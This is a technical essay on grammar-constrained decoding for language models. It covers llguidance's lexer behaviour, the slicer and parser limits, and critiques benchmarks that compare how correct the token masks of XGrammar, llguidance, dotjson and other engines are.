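Terminals are greedy by default. In version 1.0.0 of LLGuidance, the lexer ends a greedy lexeme when the next byte would leave no terminals in the list, if the text before that byte fully matches at least one of those terminals. Otherwise, the lexer reports an error. It also ends a lexeme immediately if no byte could extend it, as with an opening brace.

The lexer never goes back to an earlier point where a lexeme could have ended. If a grammar for Rust requires a digit after the decimal point, the mask therefore blocks the second dot of the valid range `1..5`, as SynCode's mask does. Because the lexer reads bytes, a similar error occurs with Julia's division sign. In `x÷y`, the lexer adds the first byte of `÷` to the name `x`, because the same byte also begins `é`. The second byte then fits no name, and the lexer cannot return to the point where `x` was complete.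 A space before the sign avoids the problem.

Greedy matching can also make a reasonable-looking grammar impossible to finish. Suppose an author wants file names such as `report.txt` and writes:

```
start: NAME ".txt"
NAME: /[a-z.]+/
```

This grammar accepts `report.txt` when read character by character. But NAME may contain letters and dots, so the lexer treats all of `report.txt` as a NAME, and the parser still expects `.txt`. Further letters and dots only lengthen the NAME, and no other character can start `.txt`. The mask never allows the end token and never becomes empty, so the run continues until its length limit. The lexer and grammar together define a language with no strings. If the grammar also allowed a single hyphen, to mean "no file", the language would contain only the hyphen, and every letter the mask admits at the start would be a false acceptance.

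The author can avoid this by putting the ending in the terminal, as in `/[a-z.]+\.txt/`. The lexer then tracks every possible place for the ending within one pattern. The author can also declare `.txt` as the suffix of the name, which makes the terminal lazy, so that it ends at its shortest match, here the first `.txt` after at least one other character.

| Definition of the file name | `report.txt` | `report.txt.txt` |
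|---|---|---|
| Greedy NAME, then `.txt` as a separate terminal | never complete | never complete |
| One greedy terminal that includes `.txt` | accepted | accepted |
| Lazy name with the suffix `.txt` | accepted | blocked after the first `.txt` |

The second and third definitions look equivalent but accept different languages. Lazy matching can have a larger effect on a pattern without a suffix. If `[0-9]+` is lazy, the lexer ends the number after its first digit, so a grammar that expects a number and then a semicolon accepts `4;` but not `42;`. When a lazy and a greedy terminal are both possible, the lexer ends the lexeme as soon as the lazy one matches, even if the greedy one could continue.

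Text can also match two greedy terminals at once, as `while` matches both the keyword and the pattern for names. A comment in the lexer's code describes a first-match rule, which would make `while` only a keyword, but the code returns a value that refers to the whole set of matching terminals. Where the grammar allows either a loop or an assignment, the parser can therefore accept `while = 3`, which most programming languages forbid. JSON schemas need this behaviour because the text `"type"` may be both a particular field name and an ordinary string.

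### The slicer

A mask that allows few tokens is quick to compute because the walk skips most of the tree. But inside a JSON string, nearly every token is valid, so the walk has to visit them all. The slicer avoids most of this work by dividing the vocabulary into groups, called slices, each with a precomputed mask and its own tree.

For JSON, the developers suggest four slices. The first holds tokens of 1 to 10 ordinary characters, meaning any except quotation marks, backslashes and control characters. The second holds the remaining tokens of up to 30 ordinary characters, the third holds longer ones, and the last holds everything else, such as tokens that contain a quotation mark. Before walking a slice, the engine checks whether every string that matches the slice's pattern could begin the rest of an allowed lexeme, and if so, it admits the whole slice.

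An exact test would be expensive, so the engine uses a simpler one. Let the slice's pattern allow at most $n_0$ repetitions of a character pattern $R$, and let the rest of the lexeme allow at most $n_1$ repetitions of $S$ before its ending. The test succeeds if

$$n_0 \le n_1 \quad \text{and} \quad R \subseteq S.$$

A token from the slice then has at most $n_1$ characters, all of which the lexeme permits, so the lexeme can still be completed after it. The test ignores the lexeme's ending, normally a closing quotation mark, and a finite list of forbidden strings, as long as each is shorter than $n_1$. Such lists occur when a schema names some fields and permits others. If `name` is already a field, an additional field cannot also be called `name`, but the token `name` must stay in the mask because the model may be writing `name2`.

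Suppose a schema limits a string to 10 characters and the model has written `"abc`. Seven characters remain, so $n_1 = 7$. The first slice has $n_0 = 10$, which exceeds 7, so the test fails. The engine then walks the slice's tree, admits tokens of up to seven characters and blocks longer ones, such as `question`. If the vocabulary had no tokens of eight to ten characters, the whole slice would be valid, but the test would still fail because it compares the limits in the patterns, not the tokens. The engine would then walk the tree and admit every token in the slice, producing the same mask as if the test had passed, but more slowly.

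The test has a limited budget, and if the budget runs out, the engine treats the answer as no and walks the tree. The engine also skips the test whenever a lazy terminal is possible, because a lazy lexeme may end in the middle of a token. In that case, a token that fits the pattern is not necessarily valid.

LLGuidance gives figures for about two million masks from MaskBench, a benchmark of mask computation on JSON schemas.

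| Tokens allowed | Slicer applied | Share of masks | Share of time | Time per mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | no | 44.6% | 20.7% | 28 µs |
| 2 to 85% | no | 1.1% | 11.0% | 576 µs |
| Over 85% | no | 0.5% | 13.0% | 1,577 µs |
| Over 85% | yes | 53.8% | 55.0% | 61 µs |

Among masks that allow over 85 per cent of tokens, those computed with the slicer took about 1/26 as long as those computed without it. The two groups come from different places in the schemas, so the ratio is only a rough measure of how much time the slicer saves. The developers have not tested the engine extensively on grammars other than JSON, though they expect suitable slices to work for common programming languages.

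The project claims an average of about 50 microseconds per mask on MaskBench and a start-up time of 2 milliseconds. It also claims that other engines take 10 to 1,000 times as long per mask, partly because of a few very slow cases. The llama.cpp documentation repeats the average and adds that 99 per cent of masks take no more than 0.5 milliseconds and the slowest takes 20 milliseconds. Li and colleagues' figures for XGrammar-2 come from different tests, so they do not show which engine is faster. But XGrammar-2 needed only 5.4 milliseconds of preparation per schema, so the project's claim of a thousandfold lead in start-up time clearly does not apply to XGrammar-2.

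### Approximations with an exact fallback

The slicer's test is approximate, but it cannot introduce errors into the mask because the engine treats only a positive result as final. After a negative result, the engine checks the tokens one by one, so a test that always returned a negative result would produce the same masks more slowly.

The same test would cause errors if both answers were final. In the example with seven characters left, blocking the slice after a no would also block the valid token `d`, making the mask incomplete. Admitting the slice on a guess would admit `question`, making the mask unsound. SynCode's partial match has this second weakness. An exact fallback avoids both errors but takes extra time.

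Some of llguidance's other shortcuts need no fallback. One is to skip a branch of the tree after a byte fails. In another, the lexer keeps a list of the bytes that can start at least one lexeme in the grammar. If a byte ends the current lexeme and is not on the list, the lexer rejects it without calling the parser. The list ignores which terminals the parser would allow at that point, so it may include invalid bytes, but a byte missing from it is always invalid there.

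Greedy matching differs from this kind of shortcut because the parser cannot try a different division once the lexer decides where a lexeme ends. This can block tokens that are valid when the grammar is read character by character, as in `1..5`. It can also admit tokens after which no valid end is possible in the narrower language that the lexer and grammar define together, as in the file-name grammar. Bouayad's engine would have a fallback in the first case, because it keeps the shorter reading as a second hypothesis. llguidance follows only one division of the text, which avoids the computation needed to follow the others.

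### Forced text and special tokens

Sometimes the grammar allows only one continuation. If an address must begin with the field `street`, only `street"` can follow `{"`. llguidance finds such forced text and converts it to tokens. A server that supports this can insert them without running the model to choose each one. If the server doesn't insert them, the mask allows only the first of these tokens, according to the code of version 0.6.26. vLLM's *backend guidance* lists inserting forced text as future work.

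The exact mask after `{"` would also allow `s`, `st` and any other token that begins the word. llguidance blocks these tokens to enforce the canonical tokenization, which is the token sequence the model's tokenizer produces for the text. The mask is therefore complete over strings but not over token sequences. In the earlier example, blocking `1]` changed the probabilities of the two possible outputs. Here every tokenization produces the same text, so blocking some of them doesn't affect which text the model outputs.

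How text is split into tokens can still affect what the model writes later. Models learn almost entirely from canonical tokenizations, and according to LLGuidance's *api.rs*, letting the model choose how to split forced text generally reduces quality and speed. The option that allows this, `no_forcing`, is recommended there only for testing.

How the end of the forced text is tokenized can depend on what follows it. The closing quotation mark of `street"` is forced, but the tokenizer may normally combine it with the following colon into one token, `":`. Forcing a lone quotation mark would rule out that token. The engine therefore removes any tokens at the end of the forced sequence that later text could change, and requires the next token to begin with the removed bytes. The model can then choose `"`, `":` or a longer token that fits.

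This restriction applies to masks, but a separate function that checks whether given tokens are valid accepts non-canonical spellings. The same engine can therefore accept `st` in one test and block it in another. A tester who compares the engine's mask with the exact mask will count `st` as a false rejection unless they turn forcing off.

llguidance also keeps special tokens out of ordinary text. These tokens mark such things as the end of a turn or the start of a model's reasoning. The lexer matches them with a separate pattern whose first byte never occurs in UTF-8, so even a pattern for arbitrary text does not include them. Apart from the end token, which the engine adds when the text is complete, a special token is valid only where the grammar names it. LLGuidance's sample grammar for a reasoning model names the markers before and after the reasoning. An author who leaves out a marker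 that the model normally uses prevents the model from writing it.

Other defaults narrow the language slightly. A grammar's author can have the engine ignore spaces between lexemes, but ignored text cannot come before the first lexeme unless the author sets another option. JSON permits a space before the opening brace, so a JSON grammar with this default rejects some valid documents. The engine also blocks invalid UTF-8 unless the author allows it.

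### Limits that stop the parser

A complicated grammar could make a single mask take seconds, so llguidance limits how much work it does. It measures the lexer's work in units called fuel. The source code gives these defaults:

| Limit | Default | When the engine can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the grammar | 500,000 symbols | before the run |
| Fuel to build the lexer | 1,000,000 | before the run |
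| Fuel for one mask | 200,000, or about 14 to 20 ms | during the run |
| New parser entries for one mask | 50,000, or about 2.5 ms | during the run |
| Entries in one parser row | 2,000 | during the run |
| Lexer states | 250,000, or about 250 to 500 MB | during the run |

The engine rejects a grammar that exceeds either of the first two limits before the model generates any text, so the user gets no output but also no faulty mask. According to a comment in the code, the schema for FHIR, a standard for health records, uses about half of the initial fuel and 200,000 grammar symbols. Some schemas in real use are therefore within a factor of two or three of the limits.

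The other four limits can stop a run partway through. The engine then returns an error instead of a mask, even if the text so far has many valid continuations. For the decoder, this is the same as an empty mask, so completeness and liveness fail at that point while soundness holds. A grammar that allows many readings of the same text is more likely to cause this, because each reading adds entries to the parser's rows.

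When the lexer runs out of fuel, it stops before testing every terminal in its current state and leaves the untested ones out of the next state. A mask based on that state could block valid tokens. The engine checks for errors before it returns a mask, so it discards the unfinished result and reports the error. The slicer's containment test can return false when its budget runs out, because the engine can still use the walk as an exact check. The walk has no fallback, so the engine has to stop.

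An empty mask is harder to recognise as a failure. If the model has an end token, the mask for a complete text contains at least that token, so an empty mask means that the text is incomplete and the decoder cannot continue. In version 0.6.26, the function that computes masks returns an error in this case and records that no extension is possible. However, *api.rs* classes that stop reason as normal, like those of runs that end properly. A program that checks only whether the stop reason was normal could therefore accept the unfinished text as valid output.

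## Tests with strings known to be valid or invalid

A bug in a cache or a limit on the parser can change a mask without anyone noticing. The simplest way to look for such faults is to run the engine on a string known to be valid or invalid. The tester splits the string into tokens, checks whether the engine's mask admits each one in turn, and passes the token to the engine if it does. After the last token, the tester checks that the mask admits the end token. The engine accepts the string if every check succeeds and rejects it otherwise. The test uses no language model, so every engine is tested on the same tokens in the same order.

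### What a string test can detect

A valid string tests completeness, but only for the tokens along its path. The toy language of `[1]` and `[11]` has six viable prefixes, from the empty text to the two complete strings. With six ordinary tokens and the end token, a mask for this language consists of 42 yes-or-no decisions, ten of which should be yes. Testing `[11]` as `[`, `11`, `]` and the end token checks four of those ten, so an engine that always blocks `1]` would pass. With a real vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a JSON document of 100 tokens checks only 101 of about 13 million decisions.

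An invalid string tests soundness less directly, because the engine may reject it at any point. For example, suppose the invalid string `[111]` is split into `[`, `1`, `11` and `]`. The mask that checks only the first byte of each token admits `11` after `[1` but no token after that, so the engine rejects the string at `]` and passes the test. This mask would pass every test with complete strings, because it is complete and handles the end token correctly, but it is neither sound nor live. SynCode's extra closing bracket is an error of the same kind.

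A tester can catch such errors by recording where the engine rejects the string. Let $k$ be the position of the first token that makes the text impossible to complete. An exact mask blocks that token. If the engine rejects the string before position $k$, it has blocked a valid token, and if it goes past $k$, it has admitted an invalid one. A test that records only acceptance or rejection misses both errors. The first error can even help an engine pass, because an engine that wrongly blocks all spaces will reject any invalid string that contains a space.

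Neither kind of string tests liveness. If an engine accepts a valid string, the decoder can finish from every point it passed through in that string. But a model can generate different text, and the test doesn't check whether the decoder can finish from there.

### The official JSON Schema tests

In January 2025, *JSONSchemaBench* reported results from this method for four open-source engines. The tests came from the JSON Schema Test Suite, which the maintainers of the JSON Schema standard wrote by hand to test validators, the programs that check finished documents. Each test case has one schema and several documents labelled valid or invalid. For a schema that requires array elements to be distinct, `[1, 2]` would be valid and `[1, 1]` invalid. An engine passes the case only if it classifies every document correctly.

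The suite groups its cases into 45 categories, most of them for a single keyword. The team dropped tests that need schemas from the web. They also dropped the category for `format`, a keyword that validators ignore by default and that covers such things as dates and email addresses. The table shows how many of the remaining 43 categories had each type of failure at least once.

| Engine | Refused to compile a schema | Over-constrained | Under-constrained | Categories passed in full |
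|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines 0.1.8 | 42 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| llama.cpp (Python package 0.3.2) | 37 | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| XGrammar 0.1.6 | 3 | 5 | 38 | 1 |
| Guidance 0.2.0rc, which uses llguidance | 25 | 7 | 1 | 13 |

The three failure columns depend on one another. If an engine refuses a schema, the tester can't try any documents on it, so the engine can't make the other two errors on that schema. Outlines has 8 under-constrained categories and XGrammar has 38, but Outlines refused schemas in all but one category, so its lower count isn't evidence that it is stricter. A category with one failure also counts the same as one in which every test failed.

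XGrammar 0.1.6 did not support limits on the length of strings and arrays, among other keywords, yet it compiled nearly every schema. An engine that ignores a keyword accepts the documents that the keyword forbids as well as those it permits, so it will look under-constrained but not over-constrained, which matches XGrammar's results. *JSONSchemaBench* describes this as a trade-off in favour of permissiveness, which can be legitimate if the engine's developers are open about it. If an engine instead refuses schemas with unsupported keywords, the user finds out before any text appears, whereas an ignored keyword goes unnoticed until a document breaks the rule.

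The llama.cpp figures cover its conversion of schemas into grammars but not its masks. Because llama.cpp offered no way to test tokens one at a time, the team used it to convert each schema into a grammar, then ran the grammar in XGrammar. An error in XGrammar's masks would therefore count against llama.cpp.

How the team wrote out the documents also affects what the tests can find. Their code uses Python's standard JSON function, which puts a space after each colon and comma, keeps the fields in the order of the test data, and writes `é` as the escape sequence `\u00e9`. An engine that requires the schema's field order can fail on a valid document whose fields come in another order. An engine that mishandles `é` when its bytes are split across two tokens will pass, because the character never appears. The code also splits each document the way the Llama 3.1 tokenizer does, so llguidance does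 not fail here for blocking other ways of splitting forced text into tokens.

Guidance did best in most of these comparisons, and three of the benchmark's authors have a stake in that result. Michał Moskal, Harsha Nori and Hudson Cooper also co-wrote *LLGuidance*, which presents the engine. Others can repeat the tests with the published code, but the engine versions tested date from late 2024. llguidance has since reached version 1.7.5, according to IBM's package page, and XGrammar has reached 0.2.6.

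### From test cases to real schemas

The test suite covers rare keywords as heavily as common ones. To test the engines on schemas people actually use, *JSONSchemaBench* also had a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, write one document for each of several thousand schemas. It counted how many schemas each engine accepted and how many of the model's documents were valid. These are the results for 1,976 medium-sized schemas from GitHub, each with 30 to 100 fields.

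| Decoder | Schemas accepted | Valid document | Valid among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 87% |
| llama.cpp | 77% | 57% | 74% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 66% |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 40% |
| OpenAI, with its own model | 13% | 12% | 92% |

A model can satisfy a keyword that the mask ignores, so XGrammar did better here than in the test suite. But a slow engine can fail even when its masks are correct. The team stopped any run that took more than 40 seconds to compile or more than 40 seconds to generate, and they attribute most of Outlines' failures to timeouts. The last column therefore measures the whole system's reliability and provides little evidence about false rejections.

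MaskBench, which llguidance's developers also use to measure speed, closes part of that gap. It adds conforming and non-conforming documents to the benchmark's schemas, as Li and colleagues explain in their paper on parser stack classification, so a tester can check both directions on real schemas without a model. MaskBench's results cover 10,163 schemas and early-2025 versions of the engines: llguidance 0.6.26, XGrammar 0.1.13, Outlines 0.1.14 and version 0.3.7 of llama.cpp's Python package. There are four runs for the three engines other than llguidance.

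| Outcome for a schema | llguidance | Range over the four other runs |
|---|---|---|
| All documents classified correctly | 7,765 | 4,250 to 5,476 |
| Engine refused to compile the schema | 2,373 | 1,292 to 3,608 |
| Validation error (valid document rejected) | 25 | 653 to 2,745 |
| Invalidation error (invalid document accepted) | 0 | 323 to 1,271 |
| Crash, timeout or lack of memory | 0 | 1 to 1,037 |

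The outcomes in each run add up to 10,163, so every schema counts once, however many documents the engine got wrong. If an engine makes both kinds of error on one schema, the table records only one. The validation and invalidation counts are therefore minimums for the number of schemas with each kind of error.

llguidance compiled 7,790 schemas and made an error on 0.3 per cent of them. This is strong evidence that, when it accepts a schema, it usually enforces that schema as written. The price is that it refused 23 per cent of the schemas. Its developers could also correct any failure that their own benchmark revealed, so the engine may do less well on schemas they have not seen. And many schemas have no valid test document. .txt, which later reused MaskBench's documents, found valid ones for 5,047 schemas, roughly half of the collection. On the rest, no false rejection can come to light.

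### Tests on programming languages

Li and colleagues (not the *XGrammar-2* team) published a more recent test in August 2026, along with their own decoder, PSC. XGrammar and GreatGramma check context-dependent tokens against the parser's stack at run time. PSC instead builds a finite automaton for each token in advance, which reads the stack and accepts it if the token is valid there. It then merges these automata into one. At run time, PSC reads the stack once and reaches a state with a finished mask.

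Li and colleagues prove that such an automaton always exists for a deterministic parser. PSC can therefore run up to 700 times as fast as the best competitor on programming languages without approximating the stack. It admits a token if the parser can read it and reach a stack from which it can read on. But Li and colleagues assume that some text can always complete the output from there. Grammars with rules that never finish break this assumption, as they do for XGrammar's early acceptance.

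The test programs came from a public collection of source code. They were the first 1,000 in each of Java, Go and SQL that Lark, a parsing library for Python, could parse. The test also used 1,000 schemas from MaskBench, with 1,337 valid and 2,072 invalid documents. The table shows the share of samples that each engine classified correctly with the Llama 3 tokenizer.

| Engine | Java | Go | SQL | JSON schemas |
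|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| llguidance | 100.0% | stopped with an error | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| GreatGramma | 100.0% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 99.6% |
| PSC | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Formatron | 99.4% | stopped responding | 67.0% | stopped responding |

Most rates are above 99 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that existing engines generally produce correct masks, but for programming languages their data support only half of that conclusion. All 3,000 programs are valid, so a mask that admitted every token at every step would score 100 per cent. The programs test completeness alone. They do so fairly well, because each program is long and a single false rejection anywhere in it counts as a failure. If an engine accepts 1,000 randomly chosen programs without an error, the share it would reject is probably below 0.3 per cent, since

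$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05.$$

That bound holds only for programs like those in the sample, which Li and colleagues did not choose at random.

The JSON documents do test both directions, but Li and colleagues first discarded every schema for which the converted grammar misclassified a document. This makes sense in a study of mask algorithms, but it removed the schema-to-grammar conversion errors that were common in MaskBench's table. XGrammar scored 100 per cent but may still fail on many of the excluded schemas, so the score can't show how much the engine has improved since early 2025.

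All of PSC's errors were rejections by the lexer, which it shares with GreatGramma. Li and colleagues trace them to two main causes. The lexer assumes that each Unicode character lies within a single token, though some tokenizers split a character across several, and it looks only one character ahead. Better code would fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires a different lexer or a grammar that avoids the difficult sequences. Only valid documents can be wrongly rejected, so PSC's errors on 0.4 per cent of all JSON samples amount to errors on about 1 per cent of the valid ones.

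llguidance failed on Go for a different reason. It reported that the parser had become too complex, an error that its limits on parser entries can cause. XGrammar, GreatGramma and PSC got through almost all the Go programs, so the texts had valid continuations when llguidance stopped. llguidance's rate on Java also fell from 100 to 94 per cent with the tokenizer of Gemma 3, which has about twice as many tokens as that of Llama 3. Li and colleagues give no reason for the drop, but the same limits could explain it, since a larger vocabulary means more work for each mask.

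The other low results may not reflect the underlying algorithms either. Formatron, a decoder with an Earley parser, rejected column aliases in SQL, which Li and colleagues suspect is a bug. They had also translated the grammars by hand for Formatron and XGrammar, so a mistake in translation could look like a faulty mask. They excluded the engines that did worst in preparation from the table, SynCode because it rejected valid tokens too often, and Outlines and llama.cpp because they were too slow.

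### Checking the finished document instead

If engines refuse or mishandle many schemas, an application can instead let the model write without a mask, validate the result, and ask again if the document is invalid. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) compared this approach with OpenAI's and Google's constrained decoding on the 9,558 schemas of *JSONSchemaBench*. It tested two versions of the retry approach, each with up to five retries. One starts from scratch after a failure, and the other shows the model the validator's error messages.

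| Model and method | Valid on first attempt | Valid in the end | Time per schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, constrained | 50.2% | – | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano, retry from scratch | 86% | 94% | 4.1 s |
| GPT-5 nano, retry with error messages | 86% | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, constrained | 77.9% | – | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retry from scratch | 91% | 97% | 3.2 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retry with error messages | 91% | 98% | 3.1 s |

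*Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports 95 per cent coverage with validation feedback, against as little as 50 per cent for popular constrained decoders. The feedback typically added one to three seconds per schema. Most surprisingly, even on the first attempt, both models produced valid documents for more schemas without constraints than with them.

The difference depends heavily on the schema. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, constrained decoding and validation with feedback achieved 97.1 and 98.5 per cent on descriptions of functions for tool calls, but 44.5 and 94.2 per cent on GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields. Error messages helped mainly on such large schemas, where they raised the rate about six points above that of retrying from scratch. An application that only calls simple tools would therefore gain little from giving up masks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's equal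 weighting of schemas may not match real use.

These results show which method more often yields a valid JSON document when a delay of a second or two is acceptable, but they do not measure how often masks are wrong. A schema counts against constrained decoding whether the service refuses it, enforces it incorrectly or runs out of time, and the published figures do not separate these cases. In the earlier *JSONSchemaBench* tests, OpenAI's service refused most schemas but nearly always produced a valid document for those it accepted, so refusals probably account for much of the gap.

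The gap is also changing quickly. *JSONSchemaBench* obtained valid documents from OpenAI's service for 12 per cent of the medium-sized GitHub schemas. Lee and colleagues obtained them for 59 per cent with GPT-5 nano when the model could reason first. Between the two tests, OpenAI switched to llguidance, which, according to LLGuidance, increased the number of schema features the service supports. The models also differed, so the switch may not explain the whole increase.

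Lee and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a theoretical limit, because JSON Schema can express conditions that no context-free grammar can. This is true of `uniqueItems` on arrays of any length. But their list also includes minimum string lengths and numerical bounds, which regular expressions can describe and Guidance already supported in late 2024. The obstacle for those keywords is implementing them efficiently.

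Validation also does not guarantee that a valid document will ever appear, and 2 to 6 per cent of schemas still had none after five retries. Lee and colleagues note that JSON is common in training data and that masks may remain useful for unfamiliar formats, or where there is no time for a second attempt. An application can also use both methods by validating the output of a constrained decoder. This catches invalid documents that an under-constrained mask let through, but not cases where the mask wrongly blocked a valid document.

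## Comparing engines' masks token by token

In 2026, .txt published a comparison of masks from three engines, one of which, dotjson, is its own commercial product. The comparison found no errors in dotjson and millions in its two open-source competitors. Picard, who wrote the article with the .txt team, argues that testing finished documents cannot show how good an engine is, because a mask can block valid tokens while every output still fits the schema. The comparison therefore checks every token in the vocabulary at each step, whereas a string test checks only one.

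### Settling a dispute between engines

The .txt team looked only at tokens on which the engines disagree, since at least one engine must be wrong about each of them. Software testers call this differential testing. Comparing each engine's mask with the exact mask would be ideal, but as Picard points out, a program that could compute the exact mask for any JSON schema would have to do the engines' own job, and testing the whole vocabulary at every step might take too long.

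The team took the 5,047 schemas from *JSONSchemaBench* for which MaskBench has a valid document. They gave llguidance 1.6.1, XGrammar 0.1.32 and dotjson 0.0.49 the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and walked through one document per schema. At each position they recorded the three masks and listed the tokens that could spell the next part of the document. They then appended a random token from this list that all three engines admitted. If the document continued with `street`, for example, they might append `s`, `st` or the whole word. This gave 431,966 positions.

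To resolve a difference between masks, the team copies the state of each engine that admitted the token and runs that engine alone from the copy until it finishes a document. The procedure favours quotation marks and closing brackets to end the document quickly. A separate program, the Python library jsonschema with added checks for formats such as dates, then validates the document.

In Picard's example, a schema asks for a date and the text so far is `"2026`. Engine A admits a slash and engine B blocks it. Engine A continues from the slash and finishes with `"2026/05/26"`. The validator rejects this because dates need hyphens, so the slash counts as a false acceptance by A. If A had admitted a hyphen that B blocked, and finished with `"2026-05-26"`, the document would be valid and the hyphen would count as a false rejection by B. If A has not finished after 500 tokens, the team drops the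 dispute.

### The counts in proportion

| Engine | False rejections | Per position | False acceptances | Per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XGrammar | 90,877 | 0.21 | 3,417,108 | 7.9 |
| llguidance | 1,470,773 | 3.4 | 429 | 0.001 |

At each position, an engine allows or blocks every token in the vocabulary, which has 151,665 tokens according to Li and colleagues. Across all positions, that makes about 65.5 billion decisions per engine. llguidance wrongly blocked about 22 tokens per million decisions, and XGrammar wrongly allowed about 52 per million.

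These averages don't show how many positions were affected. If an engine ignores a rule about the contents of a string, it may wrongly admit most of the vocabulary at a single position. Just 23 such positions could account for all of XGrammar's false acceptances, and 10 positions could account for all of llguidance's false rejections. The errors could also be spread over most of the 431,966 positions. Picard gives no breakdown by position, schema or keyword, so the totals don't show whether the errors come from a few missing features or a widespread fault.

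Missing features probably cause some of XGrammar's errors. In *We read the JSON Schema spec so you don't have to*, another .txt article from 2026, Shepherd describes a schema that asks for a date and adds the pattern `^2026`, which requires the text to start with 2026. XGrammar ignored the pattern and allowed any date. Shepherd counts 12 schema features that XGrammar compiled but did not enforce correctly, compared with one for dotjson.

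The errors also fit the earlier string tests, in which XGrammar was mostly too permissive and llguidance rarely was. llguidance's false rejections are more surprising, because it wrongly rejected documents for only 25 schemas in MaskBench. The engine versions differ, but both results could hold even for the same version, since a string test detects a wrongly blocked token only if the test document uses it.

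### What the comparison can miss

The method misses an error that all three engines make, because it detects errors only where the engines disagree. For instance, JSON Schema allows an object's fields in any order, but llguidance keeps them in the order of the schema. Where the other two engines do the same, all three block a token that starts a later field, so the method doesn't count a false rejection. An engine's score therefore depends partly on the engines it is compared with. Adding a fourth engine with different faults could reveal errors in an unchanged dotjson.

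The method also needs a finished document for each verdict, so it is least able to detect false acceptances that leave the decoder with no allowed token. For example, a mask that checks only the first byte of each token can admit a token that no other token may follow. The engine then never produces a document for the validator to reject, so the method cannot prove the false acceptance.

A permissive engine can hide another engine's false rejection. Suppose engine A ignores the date format and engine B wrongly blocks the hyphen after `"2026`. Engine A allows the hyphen, then closes the string because the procedure favours quotation marks, which produces `"2026-"`. The validator rejects this result, so the method records the hyphen as a false acceptance by A, even though it was valid, and does not count B's false rejection.

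Picard acknowledges that an error later in the document can make a valid token look invalid. He argues that this never inflates an engine's total, because the engine did make an error somewhere. But one error can be counted twice. Suppose B wrongly blocks both `-` and `-0` after `"2026`, and A's only error is to admit a closing quotation mark after `"2026-0`. A can then produce `"2026-0"` from either disputed token, by adding `0` and the quotation mark to `-`, or only the quotation mark to `-0`. If it does so both times, A gets two false acceptances for one error. The count of false acceptances is therefore not strictly a minimum, contrary to Picard's claim. The count of false rejections is a minimum if the validator is correct, because each one comes with a valid document that the blocked token could have led to.

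Dotjson's count of zero false rejections therefore depends mainly on llguidance. If dotjson wrongly blocks a token that llguidance admits, llguidance will usually finish with a valid document, since it makes few false acceptances. If llguidance also blocks the token, only XGrammar can expose the error, and XGrammar may well finish with an invalid document.

The choice of positions also affects the results. The team followed only one document per schema, so a fault in a field that the document leaves out could go unnoticed. They also stopped work on a schema as soon as any engine refused to compile it or blocked every token that could continue the document. Blocking the document is a serious error, but an engine that does so adds nothing further to its total for that schema. The procedure chooses tokens at random, so many positions lie in the middle of words, where a model would rarely end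 a token.

dotjson refused to compile 403 of the 5,047 schemas, llguidance 424 and XGrammar 38. Depending on how far these refusals overlap, the comparison of masks covers between 4,182 and 4,623 schemas. Picard nevertheless describes dotjson's zero as a result across more than 5,000.

### Errors counted as intended behaviour

The zeros also depend on what counts as an error. Picard's team excluded disagreements that they attributed to deliberate choices by an engine's developers, such as narrower rules for email addresses, blocking text that spells one of the model's reserved tokens, and llguidance's handling of forced text. The excluded disagreements outnumber those still counted as errors.

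| Engine | Set aside as intended | Counted as errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 3,364,811 | 0 | 3,364,811 |
| llguidance | 3,549,667 | 1,471,202 | 5,020,869 |
| XGrammar | 5,064,714 | 3,507,985 | 8,572,699 |

If the excluded cases were counted, dotjson would still have the lowest total, but llguidance's would be only about one and a half times as high. Many of the exclusions are probably justified. Blocking `st` where the engine is about to insert `street` does not change the text, and few users want comments inside an email address. But .txt knows better what its own engine is meant to do than what its competitors' engines are meant to do, and the article gives examples of intended behaviour but no general rule for recognising it.

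This decision matters for the schema keyword `oneOf`, which requires a value to match exactly one of several descriptions, while `anyOf` requires at least one. If one description allows integers from 0 upwards and the other allows integers up to 10, then `oneOf` forbids 5 because it matches both. According to Shepherd, dotjson treats `oneOf` as `anyOf` by default, so it admits 5. He calls this dotjson's one unsound feature, but says that most applications want it and most major JSON engines do the same. A strict comparison would count it as a false acceptance wherever another engine blocked the value. dotjson's score of zero means either that no such case arose or that .txt classed the behaviour as intended.

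As of October 2026, no one appears to have replicated the test independently. The developers of XGrammar and llguidance do not appear to have published a reply, though they may have discussed the results in their issue trackers. Repeating the test requires access to dotjson, which .txt grants on request. Both competitors have since released newer versions. XGrammar has reached 0.2.6, with the corrections described earlier, and MLC mentions llguidance 1.8 in the notes for a preview of that release. Some of the errors Picard counted may be gone, and new features may have introduced others.

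### How a blocked token changes a valid output

A false rejection matters to a user only if the model would have chosen the blocked token. Suppose a schema asks for a temperature as a number, the correct answer is −5, and the mask wrongly blocks the minus sign. Before masking, the model gives the minus sign a probability of 0.92, the digit `5` 0.05, the digit `0` 0.02 and other digits 0.01 in total. Alpay and Senturk's masking formula divides every remaining probability by $1 - b$, where $b$ is the total probability of the blocked tokens. Here $1 - b$ is 0.08, so `5` rises to 0.625 and `0` to 0.25. The model will probably write `{"temperature":5}`, which fits the schema but is wrong.

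While preparing their tests of PSC, Li and colleagues discovered that the SQL grammar supplied with SynCode had no rule for the operator `NOT` in conditions. A mask for that grammar prevents a model from writing `WHERE NOT country = 'France'`. The model may find another correct form, such as `country <> 'France'`, or it may write `country = 'France'` and retrieve the rows it should have excluded. Either query would run without an error. Li and colleagues repaired the grammar before they measured accuracy, so they did not measure how much the omission affected it.

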